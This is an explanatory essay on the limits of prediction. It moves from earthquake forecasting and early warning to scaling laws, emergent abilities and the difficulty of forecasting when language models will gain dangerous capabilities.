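Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, confirmed that the correction removes the signal, but argued that it might also remove real slip. They tested this by adding an artificial slip signal to a stretch of real GPS noise, and the correction removed that too. With other stretches of noise, however, the correction generally made the artificial signal easier to see, so this defence is fairly weak.

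Bletery and Nocquet also shuffled the expected movements among the stations that had recorded the same earthquake. If the signal were only noise shared by the stations, shuffling should make little difference. About 6.5% of the shuffled versions gave a rise at least as strong as the original, which is some evidence for real slip but much less striking than 0.03%. The signal weakened greatly when they removed the three earthquakes that contributed most to the sum, but it became somewhat stronger by their main measure when they added 19 earthquakes. They consider real slip the more likely explanation but say the question is still open.

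Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, found another way to get a false signal. They applied the method to 24 stations around the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023. Slip seemed to accelerate for several hours beforehand, and this time the signal remained after they removed the common noise. None of 192 earlier times, which they treated as fake earthquakes, came close to matching it. But the earthquake struck at 01:17 UTC, and they had processed each day's data separately, which caused a jump at midnight. When they processed the two days as one continuous series, the acceleration vanished. The error matters mainly for earthquakes soon after midnight UTC, so it can't explain all of the 2023 result.

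Even if the 2023 signal is real, nobody could have used it as a warning. The calculation requires the location and slip direction of the coming earthquake, and Bletery and Nocquet say that detecting the signal before a single earthquake is out of reach.

Researchers are still finding candidate precursors. *Remotely sensing stress evolution in elastic media* (2025) reports unusual patterns in background seismic noise days before five earthquakes, including the one in Türkiye, but does not present them as ready for operational use. Estimating the false-alarm rate would require knowing how often the same patterns appear when no earthquake follows.

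Foreshocks remain the most promising warning sign of a large earthquake, but seismologists can't tell them apart from ordinary small earthquakes until the large one happens. Université Côte d'Azur's *When Small Tremors Trigger Major Earthquakes* (2026) describes laboratory experiments in which foreshocks affected how quickly a larger earthquake started. *Large Mendocino transform fault earthquakes' foreshock and aftershock characteristics* (Liu, Liu and Tan, 2026) notes that certain faults under the ocean seem to produce far more foreshocks than similar faults on land, which may make their large earthquakes easier to predict.

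### What seismologists can forecast

The regular pattern of sizes that makes single earthquakes hard to predict makes their long-run frequency fairly easy to estimate. The Gutenberg–Richter law says that

log₁₀ N = a − bM

where N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a region over some period, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. With b = 1, each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. A region with 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more should therefore have about 100 of magnitude 5 or more and about 10 of magnitude 6 or more.

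Seismologists can therefore use frequent small earthquakes to estimate the rate of large ones, even where they have recorded few or no large ones. The estimate is sensitive to b, since a value of 0.9 would give 16 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more instead of 10. It also becomes unreliable near the top of the scale, where the largest earthquakes are rarer than the simple law implies. Engineers use such long-run estimates to design buildings that can withstand the expected shaking.

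Over days and weeks, the best guide is recent earthquakes. The rate of aftershocks falls roughly as

n(t) = K / (t + c)^p

where t is the time since the main earthquake, K depends largely on its size, c is a small constant and p is close to 1. Ten days after the earthquake, aftershocks are about a tenth as frequent as they were after one day. In a common type of forecasting model, known as ETAS, every earthquake temporarily raises the chance of more earthquakes nearby, and each of those raises it again.

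Suppose seismologists expect 100 aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more in the first week. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, they should expect one of these to be magnitude 6 or more, and the chance of at least one that large is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. Under Omori's law with p = 1 and c = 0.05 days, they should expect about 4% as many aftershocks in the week that begins on day 30, so the chance of one of magnitude 6 or more falls to about 4%.

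Seismologists relabel an earthquake a foreshock if a larger one follows it. In southern California, about 6% of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more are followed by a larger one within five days and 10 km. Most of these larger earthquakes are still too small to do damage.

### Why a hundredfold increase seldom justifies evacuation

Suppose the chance of a large earthquake near a city is normally 0.01% a week, or about one every 190 years. Then a cluster of small earthquakes raises the chance a hundredfold. Seismologists call this factor the probability gain, and *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* (2013) treats increasing it as a research goal, for example by locating slow slip on faults. A gain of 100 would be a scientific achievement, but the chance of a large earthquake that week would still be only 1%. If the city evacuated on every such warning, 99 evacuations in 100 would be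 unnecessary.

The false-alarm rate can still look excellent. Over 20,000 weeks, or about 380 years, the city would expect two large earthquakes. Suppose it receives 100 warnings in that time, only one of which is correct, and the other earthquake comes without warning. The 99 false alarms are spread over 19,998 weeks without a large earthquake, so the false-alarm rate is only 0.5%. Yet residents would have to leave their homes about once every four years, and only about one in five would see a correct warning in an 80-year lifetime. They would probably start ignoring the warnings long before a correct one came.

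A simple rule is to act when the probability of the event is greater than C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would prevent. At a probability of 1%, evacuation is worthwhile only if it would prevent losses more than 100 times its cost. Cheaper measures, such as parking fire engines outdoors or keeping people out of buildings that an earlier earthquake has damaged, can easily pass this test.

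### Early warning

Earthquake early warning detects a rupture that has already begun and alerts people before the strongest shaking reaches them, so it is not a form of prediction. An earthquake sends out fast P waves, which do relatively little damage, and slower S waves, which do much more. Sensors near the epicentre pick up the P waves. A computer then estimates the earthquake's location and size and sends an alert, which travels far faster than either wave.

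S waves travel at about 3.5 km per second, so they take around 29 seconds to reach a town 100 km away. If an early-warning alert goes out five seconds after the rupture begins, the town gets about 24 seconds' warning. Within about 17 km of the epicentre, the S waves arrive before the alert. sisma's *Why Earthquakes Resist Prediction, and What Seismology Offers Instead* (2026) puts the usual warning time at seconds to tens of seconds. That is long enough to get under a table or stop a train.

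Large earthquakes can start like small ones, which also makes early warning difficult. A rupture that spreads at 3 km per second takes over half a minute to cover 100 km, so the first alert may go out before the earthquake has reached its full size.

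## Can a larger model's abilities be extrapolated from smaller models?

Seismologists use frequent small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones will strike. AI developers similarly use small models to predict how a much larger one will perform. Small models take little compute to train, so developers train many of them and fit a formula to the results. These formulas, called scaling laws, predict pretraining loss well, but they predict scores on particular tasks much less well.

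Developers can predict a score this way only if their small models already do better than guessing. When small models score near zero, there is hardly any trend to extrapolate, and *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a standard fit then overestimates the larger model's score.

### The law for loss

The most widely used scaling law for loss is

loss = ε + a/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term, ε, is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It isn't zero, because text is partly unpredictable: nobody can be sure which word follows "She opened the". The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these penalties shrink. Researchers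 train models of many sizes on different amounts of text, then look for the five constants that best fit the measured losses.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the constants from 240 of DeepMind's training runs:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text, this gives 1.8172 + 0.3572 + 0.3557 = 2.5301. Suppose a developer wants to predict the loss of a model with 70 times as many of each, or 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute, roughly 6 × N × D, is 4,900 times larger. The size penalty shrinks by a factor of 70^0.3478, or about 4.4, and the data penalty by about 4.7, so the predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

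If the developer had enlarged the model but kept the 20 billion tokens, the data penalty would have stayed at 0.3557, and no model, however large, could have reached a loss below 2.17.

Researchers disagreed early on about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows simple power laws, some over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to train very large models on a relatively modest amount of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher used about one token per parameter.

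Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as in the example above. The formula above gives a predicted loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, although Gopher is four times larger and took a similar amount of compute to train. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the earlier advice to extrapolating from the first part of training runs instead of from finished runs. So a trend that holds over seven orders of magnitude can still lead to the wrong decision.

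The program that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit their constants stopped too early, as Besiroglu and colleagues discovered when they tried to reproduce the result. The original constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.92 instead of 1.97. That difference is about a third of the 0.157 by which Chinchilla's predicted loss exceeds ε. The original confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

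### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code. It fitted a simpler law, loss = aC^b + c, where compute (C) is the only input, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used no partial results from GPT-4's own run. The prediction was very close, though OpenAI shows this in a chart and gives no error figure.

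Whether a loss forecast is "very close" depends on how much the loss changes with compute. At Chinchilla's size, doubling the training compute lowers the loss in the formula above by only about 0.9%, so a 1% forecast error is about as large as the effect of doubling compute.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. For this it used models with at most a thousandth of the compute and assumed that

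−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^−k

Suppose every problem in some group has a pass rate of 5% with a ten-thousandth of the final compute and 10% with a thousandth. The left side then falls from 3.00 to 2.30, so it shrinks by 23% for each tenfold increase in compute. Three more tenfold increases reach the final compute and bring the left side down to 1.05, a pass rate of about 35%.

OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

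This is good evidence that developers can forecast some scores across a thousandfold increase in compute. But the method only works for problems that every small model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI had no forecast for the hardest problems, which are the ones where a new ability would appear. It also reports at least one surprise, on a task called Hindsight Neglect. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

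### How many small runs does it take?

A law can fit existing models well and still predict larger ones badly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the standard law to all of Hoffmann's runs at fixed compute budgets, and it described them well. When they fitted it only to runs that used at most a fiftieth of the compute of the largest ones, its predictions got worse, and they worsened further as the gap widened. Li and Maddison's own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model processes before each adjustment, did better at up to 1,000 times the compute, but their largest models had only 2 billion parameters.

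The standard approach has worked better in particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a scaling law for models trained on particle-physics data. The law predicted the loss of five later models to within 1%, even though they used up to 113 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. Before fitting the law, the researchers tried several learning rates at each model size and kept only the best run.

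That last step may matter more than the formula. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting the developer chooses before training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They varied how many hyperparameter settings they tried at each size. With 4 settings, they found no law. With 16, they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

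Small models need much more careful tuning than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of including a good setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A researcher who makes only a few tries will usually overestimate the lowest loss the smallest models can reach, by an amount that depends on luck, and a trend line fitted to those results will be wrong.

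Some apparent unpredictability therefore comes from the experiments rather than the models. This is encouraging for developers, who can train 1,024 models with 34 million parameters each for the cost of training one with a billion. But outsiders can't infer the law from the handful of models that a company chooses to publish.

Careful tuning doesn't remove the error in long extrapolations. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to different samples of their small runs, the fits agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mostly because their estimates of ε varied so much. Small models provide less information about ε than about the law's other constants, but predictions for larger models depend on it more. In the worked example, ε makes up 72% of the predicted loss for the model with 1 billion parameters and 92% for the one with 70 billion.

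### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so fluctuations in individual predictions mostly cancel out. It also changes gradually, because a model that raises the probability of the right word from 10% to 12% gets a slightly lower loss even if some other word is still its first choice.

One might expect the average score on a long multiple-choice test to behave just as well. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why it often doesn't. Evaluators typically score such a test in three steps:

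1. They look up the probability that the model gives to each available answer.
2. They rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. They mark the question as correct if the right answer has the highest probability.

The loss on the question depends only on the probability of the right answer. The score depends on the wrong answers too.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to the right answer and 0.20 to each of three wrong answers, so it gets the question right. A larger model assigns 0.45 to the right answer, 0.50 to one of the wrong answers, and 0.05 to the other two combined. The loss on this question has improved from −ln 0.40 = 0.92 to −ln 0.45 = 0.80, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, one would have to predict how much probability each wrong answer will receive.

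Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step reduces predictability, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the result followed training compute. On a set of difficult school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, the correlation was that high for only about 40%. Marking each question right or wrong weakened the link further. The same pattern appeared on the other benchmarks.

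Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because the effects of probability moving between wrong answers don't cancel as random errors would. Each effect depends on whether either wrong answer was close to overtaking the right one. A finer-grained score isn't enough either. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

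They suggest fitting a separate trend to the probability that models give each wrong answer to each question. But in their data, models that gave the right answer the same probability could differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they gave the wrong ones. Nobody had shown that such trends could be extrapolated to larger models.

This mechanism applies only to multiple-choice tests. A cyber range has no list of wrong answers, so if attacks on one turn out to be hard to forecast, there must be another reason. But scores on other kinds of tests also usually depend on more than the quantity that scaling laws predict.

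### How many tasks follow a trend?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed an earlier study's results on 46 tasks to see how models' scores on each task changed as loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or suddenly improved.

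The 39% depends on how the tasks are tested as well as on the tasks themselves. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and at least three of these gave different results there. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had an irregular trend in the first study and a clean one in the second. The two studies differed in the number of answer choices they gave the models, among other things. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study, but only because the models in that study had losses too similar for a trend to show.

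Even the choice of text used to measure loss matters. On one reading-comprehension task, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed.

Better experiments might therefore raise the 39%, as the authors acknowledge. The figure also counts only tasks that follow one form of trend, and a task can follow a different curve and still be predictable. But it is a reasonable warning for anyone who picks a benchmark and assumes that a line through three small models will continue. They would first need to check that the line predicts a medium-sized model, and then that it still does after the data or the test format changes.

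Predicting the irregular tasks might also require a more flexible method than a line. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs, much as GraphCast was trained on an archive of past weather. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicts the scores for the rest. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve the true future loss.

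The S-shaped curve's error was about four times larger on unfamiliar families of models than on familiar ones. The network was more robust, and its uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate, with its 80% ranges containing the true score 77.6% of the time. However, it needs data from the start of a training run, so it can't be used to predict the score of a model whose training hasn't begun.

### The best score that a given amount of compute can buy

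All of these methods track models through pretraining, but later training can make their scores differ widely, as it did for GPT-4o and o3. For safety, the average score at a given amount of compute matters less than the highest score anyone can reach with it.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to estimate this upper edge. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. The models date from 2022 to March 2026, and nearly all have downloadable weights. For each benchmark they fitted the curve

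score = y₀ + h / (1 + e^−(k + mz))

where z is the logarithm of pretraining compute. The score starts near y₀, climbs and levels off at y₀ + h. They didn't fit the curve through the middle of the data. They chose the constants so that 98% of models at each level of compute should fall on or below it, which makes the result less sensitive to freak scores than the single best model would be. At 10^24 operations, the curve reaches 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition maths and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

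Next they checked whether the curve stayed the same over time. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, which cover science questions, professional knowledge and two kinds of reasoning puzzle, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many new models scored above the curve on competition maths and, to a lesser extent, on instruction-following. They also tested later models themselves, some a year newer than the leaderboard's last entries, and found that the old curves still bounded the best scores, with maths the main exception.

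The stable results are a bit weaker than they seem. A margin of two points either side of 98% means that up to 4% of new models could beat the curve, twice as many as intended. Using one fixed ceiling per benchmark, regardless of compute, gave an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the curve. Zhang and colleagues also tested each curve only at levels of compute that both periods covered. They found that the same compute gives roughly the same score a few months later, but this doesn't show what score ten times as much compute would give.

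The maths result is more worrying for forecasters. In a separate analysis by size, Zhang and colleagues estimated the best attainable score on hard competition maths for models with 13 billion parameters. This estimate rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end, while the estimate for professional knowledge rose from 15% to 52%. Models straight after pretraining were already close to the best attainable score on knowledge tests but far below it on maths, so much of the gain in maths must have come from later training.

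Hacking is probably more like maths in this respect. A computer can check whether an exploit worked, just as it can check a numerical answer, which makes both suitable for reinforcement learning. If so, a ceiling for hacking ability estimated from last year's models would be too low this year, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### Following an expert's solution

A developer could also look for a better measurement to extrapolate. Loss on general text reflects much that is unrelated to the task, while a task score records only success or failure. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses measures that fall between the two. The model being tested is given a worked solution by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model, and is scored on how well it predicts each token of that solution from the ones before.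 For example, one measure checks whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely ones. The scoring can also give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model's predictions were uncertain. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the previous ones.

Combining ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting them gives 80 proxy metrics. Patel and colleagues first used them to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning tests that were not used to choose the metrics. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for rankings by loss on general web text.

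They then took one open model with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-3-7B, and fitted trends to its first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error was 2.4 percentage points when they extrapolated from a proxy metric, compared with 5.9 points from loss and 5.5 from compute.

The errors behind these averages varied widely between benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the error was 0.3 points with the proxy metric and 9.4 with loss. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the prediction from the proxy metric was off by 6.9 points, while the prediction from compute was almost exactly right. The proxy metric was the best of the three on only five of the ten benchmarks. Its advantage was avoiding the largest errors, some of which exceeded 10 points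 with the other methods.

The study used a single model and a single end point for each benchmark, so luck could account for part of the difference. It extrapolates along one training run, not from small models to a large one. The study did not test the method on tasks where a model has to act over many steps, and no single metric worked best everywhere.

### From a benchmark score to a dangerous ability

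A developer therefore has a fair chance of forecasting a larger model's score on a specific benchmark to within a few percentage points. This requires that the small models already score above chance, that the data and training methods stay the same, and that the fit has passed a test on a medium-sized model. Whether the forecast is accurate enough depends on how steeply the score rises near the threshold.

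Suppose a score near the threshold rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. An error of 2.4 points is then equivalent to a 1.7-fold error in compute, and an error of 5.5 points to a 3.5-fold error. If the developer's compute grows fourfold each year, the forecast date is off by about five months in the first case and eleven in the second. An error of five months would be tolerable for planning safeguards if the forecast came a year or two ahead. But this calculation assumes that only compute changes. A new training method like those that greatly raised maths scores could bring the date forward by much more.

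Many dangerous abilities have no such benchmark. Anterola and colleagues found no adequate one in biology, for example. A developer could forecast the next model's loss to within 1% and still not know whether the model will help a novice make a weapon, because no series of past scores connects loss to that ability.

A partial solution is to use findings from a model that experts have already studied thoroughly. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities once they reach the same loss, even if those capabilities were impossible to predict. The findings should therefore apply to a differently built model with the same data and loss, at least before any further training. This helps a company whose new model matches the loss of one of its earlier models, but it doesn't help with a model whose loss is lower than any before it, which is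 the kind most likely to cross a new threshold.

The developer could instead forecast the score on a substitute, such as a written test of laboratory knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this forecast might be fairly accurate, since knowledge tests were among the stable ones. But the developer would still have to guess what score corresponds to real help in a laboratory, because that can't be calculated from a scaling law.

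Proxy metrics are more promising here because they need a worked solution but not a model that can produce one. Patel and colleagues suggest that experts could write such solutions for fields where current models are not yet competent. Someone could do this for a network attack. But following an expert's attack is easier than planning one, and nobody has yet measured the gap between the two abilities.

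## Do abilities appear suddenly, or do the tests make it look that way?

A developer can't extrapolate from a score that is still at chance, and on some tasks scores stay there until models are very large. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases and calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against training compute, the line is flat at chance, then rises sharply.

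"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers as one example. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better. Some prompting methods also help only above a certain amount of training compute. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help until models were trained with about 10^23 operations.

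Experts can easily misread the flat part of such a curve. The largest GPT-3 model failed a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind, with about eight times as much compute, and PaLM succeeded on the same test.

The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and more training compute, scored close to chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason.

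They also acknowledged that a test that gives credit only for a complete and exact answer can hide steady improvement on parts of the answer. On six of the tasks, loss was already falling while scores were still near chance. But they considered hidden improvement an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because similar jumps appear on many classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly correct.

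### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this weakness into a general explanation. Suppose a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. Its probability of getting a token right, p = e^(−loss), then rises smoothly too. If an answer has L tokens and the test accepts only a perfect answer, then

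score ≈ p^L

The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps that must all succeed. For a task with 32 steps, the number in the cyber range The Last Ones, it gives:

| Success rate per step | Average number of successful steps | Chance that all 32 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25.6 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 28.8 | 3% |
| 95% | 30.4 | 19% |
| 99% | 31.7 | 72% |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of successful steps rises by about a quarter, while the chance of completing the task rises roughly 900-fold. An evaluator who counted steps would see modest progress with each model, but one who counted only completed tasks would see models that can't do the task, followed by one that usually can.

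Small tests exaggerate how suddenly abilities appear, because a model with a 3% chance of completing a task will usually fail all of its first ten attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, which they asked to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they required exact answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers.

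They also looked at the abilities that Wei had labelled as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. With around 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 families of models, there are roughly 88,000 curves, so a few could jump by luck. Finally, they chose scoring rules strict enough to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any.

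Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities seem to be mirages, not that language models can't have any. Some people still thought the paper had settled the matter. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer said that the concern about unpredictable abilities could perhaps be put to bed. According to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the US House science committee described the 2022 findings as "debunked". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

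Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Wei and colleagues' formal definition doesn't mention suddenness, so an ability that builds up in small increments could qualify, as CSET points out. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they clearly have sudden changes in mind.

### When the steps are not independent

The formula p^L assumes that success at one step doesn't affect success at another, and that all steps are equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is true of language models, though the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

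For a long attack, the formula could be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of steps, but all its failures have the same cause, such as misunderstanding the network's layout. In each attempt it gets either all 32 steps right or none, so it completes the task 90% of the time instead of 3%. A model that can recover from mistakes also does much better than the formula implies. If it notices each failure and gets a second, independent try, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing the task rises to 72%.

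A single hard step has the opposite effect. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of 31 steps and 10% of the time at the 32nd, its average success rate is 96%. Putting that average into the formula gives a 29% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 7%. Forecasting success on the whole attack therefore requires knowing which steps are hard and how well the model recovers from mistakes.

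### When only complete success counts

Even if a finer scoring rule removed every jump in test scores, dangerous abilities might still arrive suddenly. An attacker whose AI completes 30 of 32 steps may never reach the data they wanted. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares such tasks to jumping over a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as they approach one metre. In a network attack, the defences determine how capable the AI must be to succeed, whatever scoring rule researchers use.

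The best objection to this argument is that a sharp rise can still be predictable. If the athlete now jumps 90 cm and has been gaining 5 cm a month, their coach can estimate when they will clear the hurdle. The same reasoning works for the 32-step task. Suppose the first two models in a series complete it 0.08% and 3.4% of the time, as in the top two rows of the table. The negative logarithms of these rates are 7.14 and 3.37, so the second is 0.47 times the first. If the value falls by the same ratio again, it will be 1.59 for the next model, which means a success rate of 20%, close to the 19% in the table. OpenAI used a similar method to forecast GPT-4's coding scores.

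The first rate is hard to measure. A model that succeeds 0.08% of the time needs about 1,260 attempts, on average, for one success. At 100 million tokens an attempt, that is 126 billion tokens. Counting completed steps takes far fewer tokens, but someone has to identify the steps beforehand.

For many dangerous tasks, nobody has done that. CSET notes that Schaeffer and colleagues devised their smooth measures only after other researchers had reported the jumps. It gives the example of an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. Models at the time didn't seem to help. It would be hard to find an easily measured quantity that improves smoothly and shows when a later model will help. Windows on Theory makes the more general point that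 people often don't know how to divide a complex task into simpler parts until they have solved it.

The objection is therefore fairly strong for simulated network attacks, which come with a list of steps, and much weaker for biological weapons.

The faster models improve, the less lead time a sharp curve allows. If the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of completing 32 steps rises from 3% to 19%, then 44%, then 67%, over three years. If the error rate halves every four months, the same rise takes one year.

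Serious harm could also begin well before the curve reaches its steepest part. An attacker with a 3% chance of success per attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, if the attempts are independent and the defenders don't react to the failures.

### Jumps that survive a finer score

Some jumps remain when researchers change the scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on 12 benchmarks and compared its scores with its pretraining loss.

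On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were exam questions and maths word problems in each language. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise.

Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions by the probability the model gave to the right answer, which can change continuously. The flat stretch and the turn were still there. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear, did start to improve earlier. But before the threshold, no model did better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four answers a probability of 25%. Adding up the squared errors for all four answers gives 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The early improvement probably came from models becoming less confident in wrong answers while still unable to identify the right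 one.

This is good evidence that scoring rules don't explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on models' internal workings, reaches the same conclusion, citing sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. But Du and colleagues applied the finer scores only to the exam questions, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the flat stretch on the maths problems. Scores also rose gradually after the threshold, so a developer who tested often enough would notice the ability while it was still weak.

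A loss threshold could be very useful to forecasters because they can predict loss well, but they can't find the threshold until some model has crossed it. The 2.2 threshold also doesn't apply to models that are trained on different text or that split text into tokens differently. Du and colleagues add that there may be no new thresholds at larger scales.

### Models that differ only by chance

Studies of scaling usually plot one model at each size, which hides the effect of chance. A number called the seed determines the random values from which a model starts training, and often the order of its training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

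Researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, training 200 models at each size from different random seeds. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that did poorly. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once the successful group became the larger one. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually get the most common result, and so will usually see a jump.

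Suppose a model's chance of learning a task is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes, and a developer trains one model at each size. The first model to succeed is the smallest 10% of the time, the second 27%, the third 32%, the fourth 22% and the largest 9%. Although the chance of learning the task rises in even steps, the developer can't reliably predict which model will be the first to succeed.

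The two groups were still distinct when Zhao and colleagues scored models by loss on the test questions instead of exact answers, so the scoring rule alone didn't cause the split. They also found a real minimum size. Models with one layer never learned the method, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so someone who looked at one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

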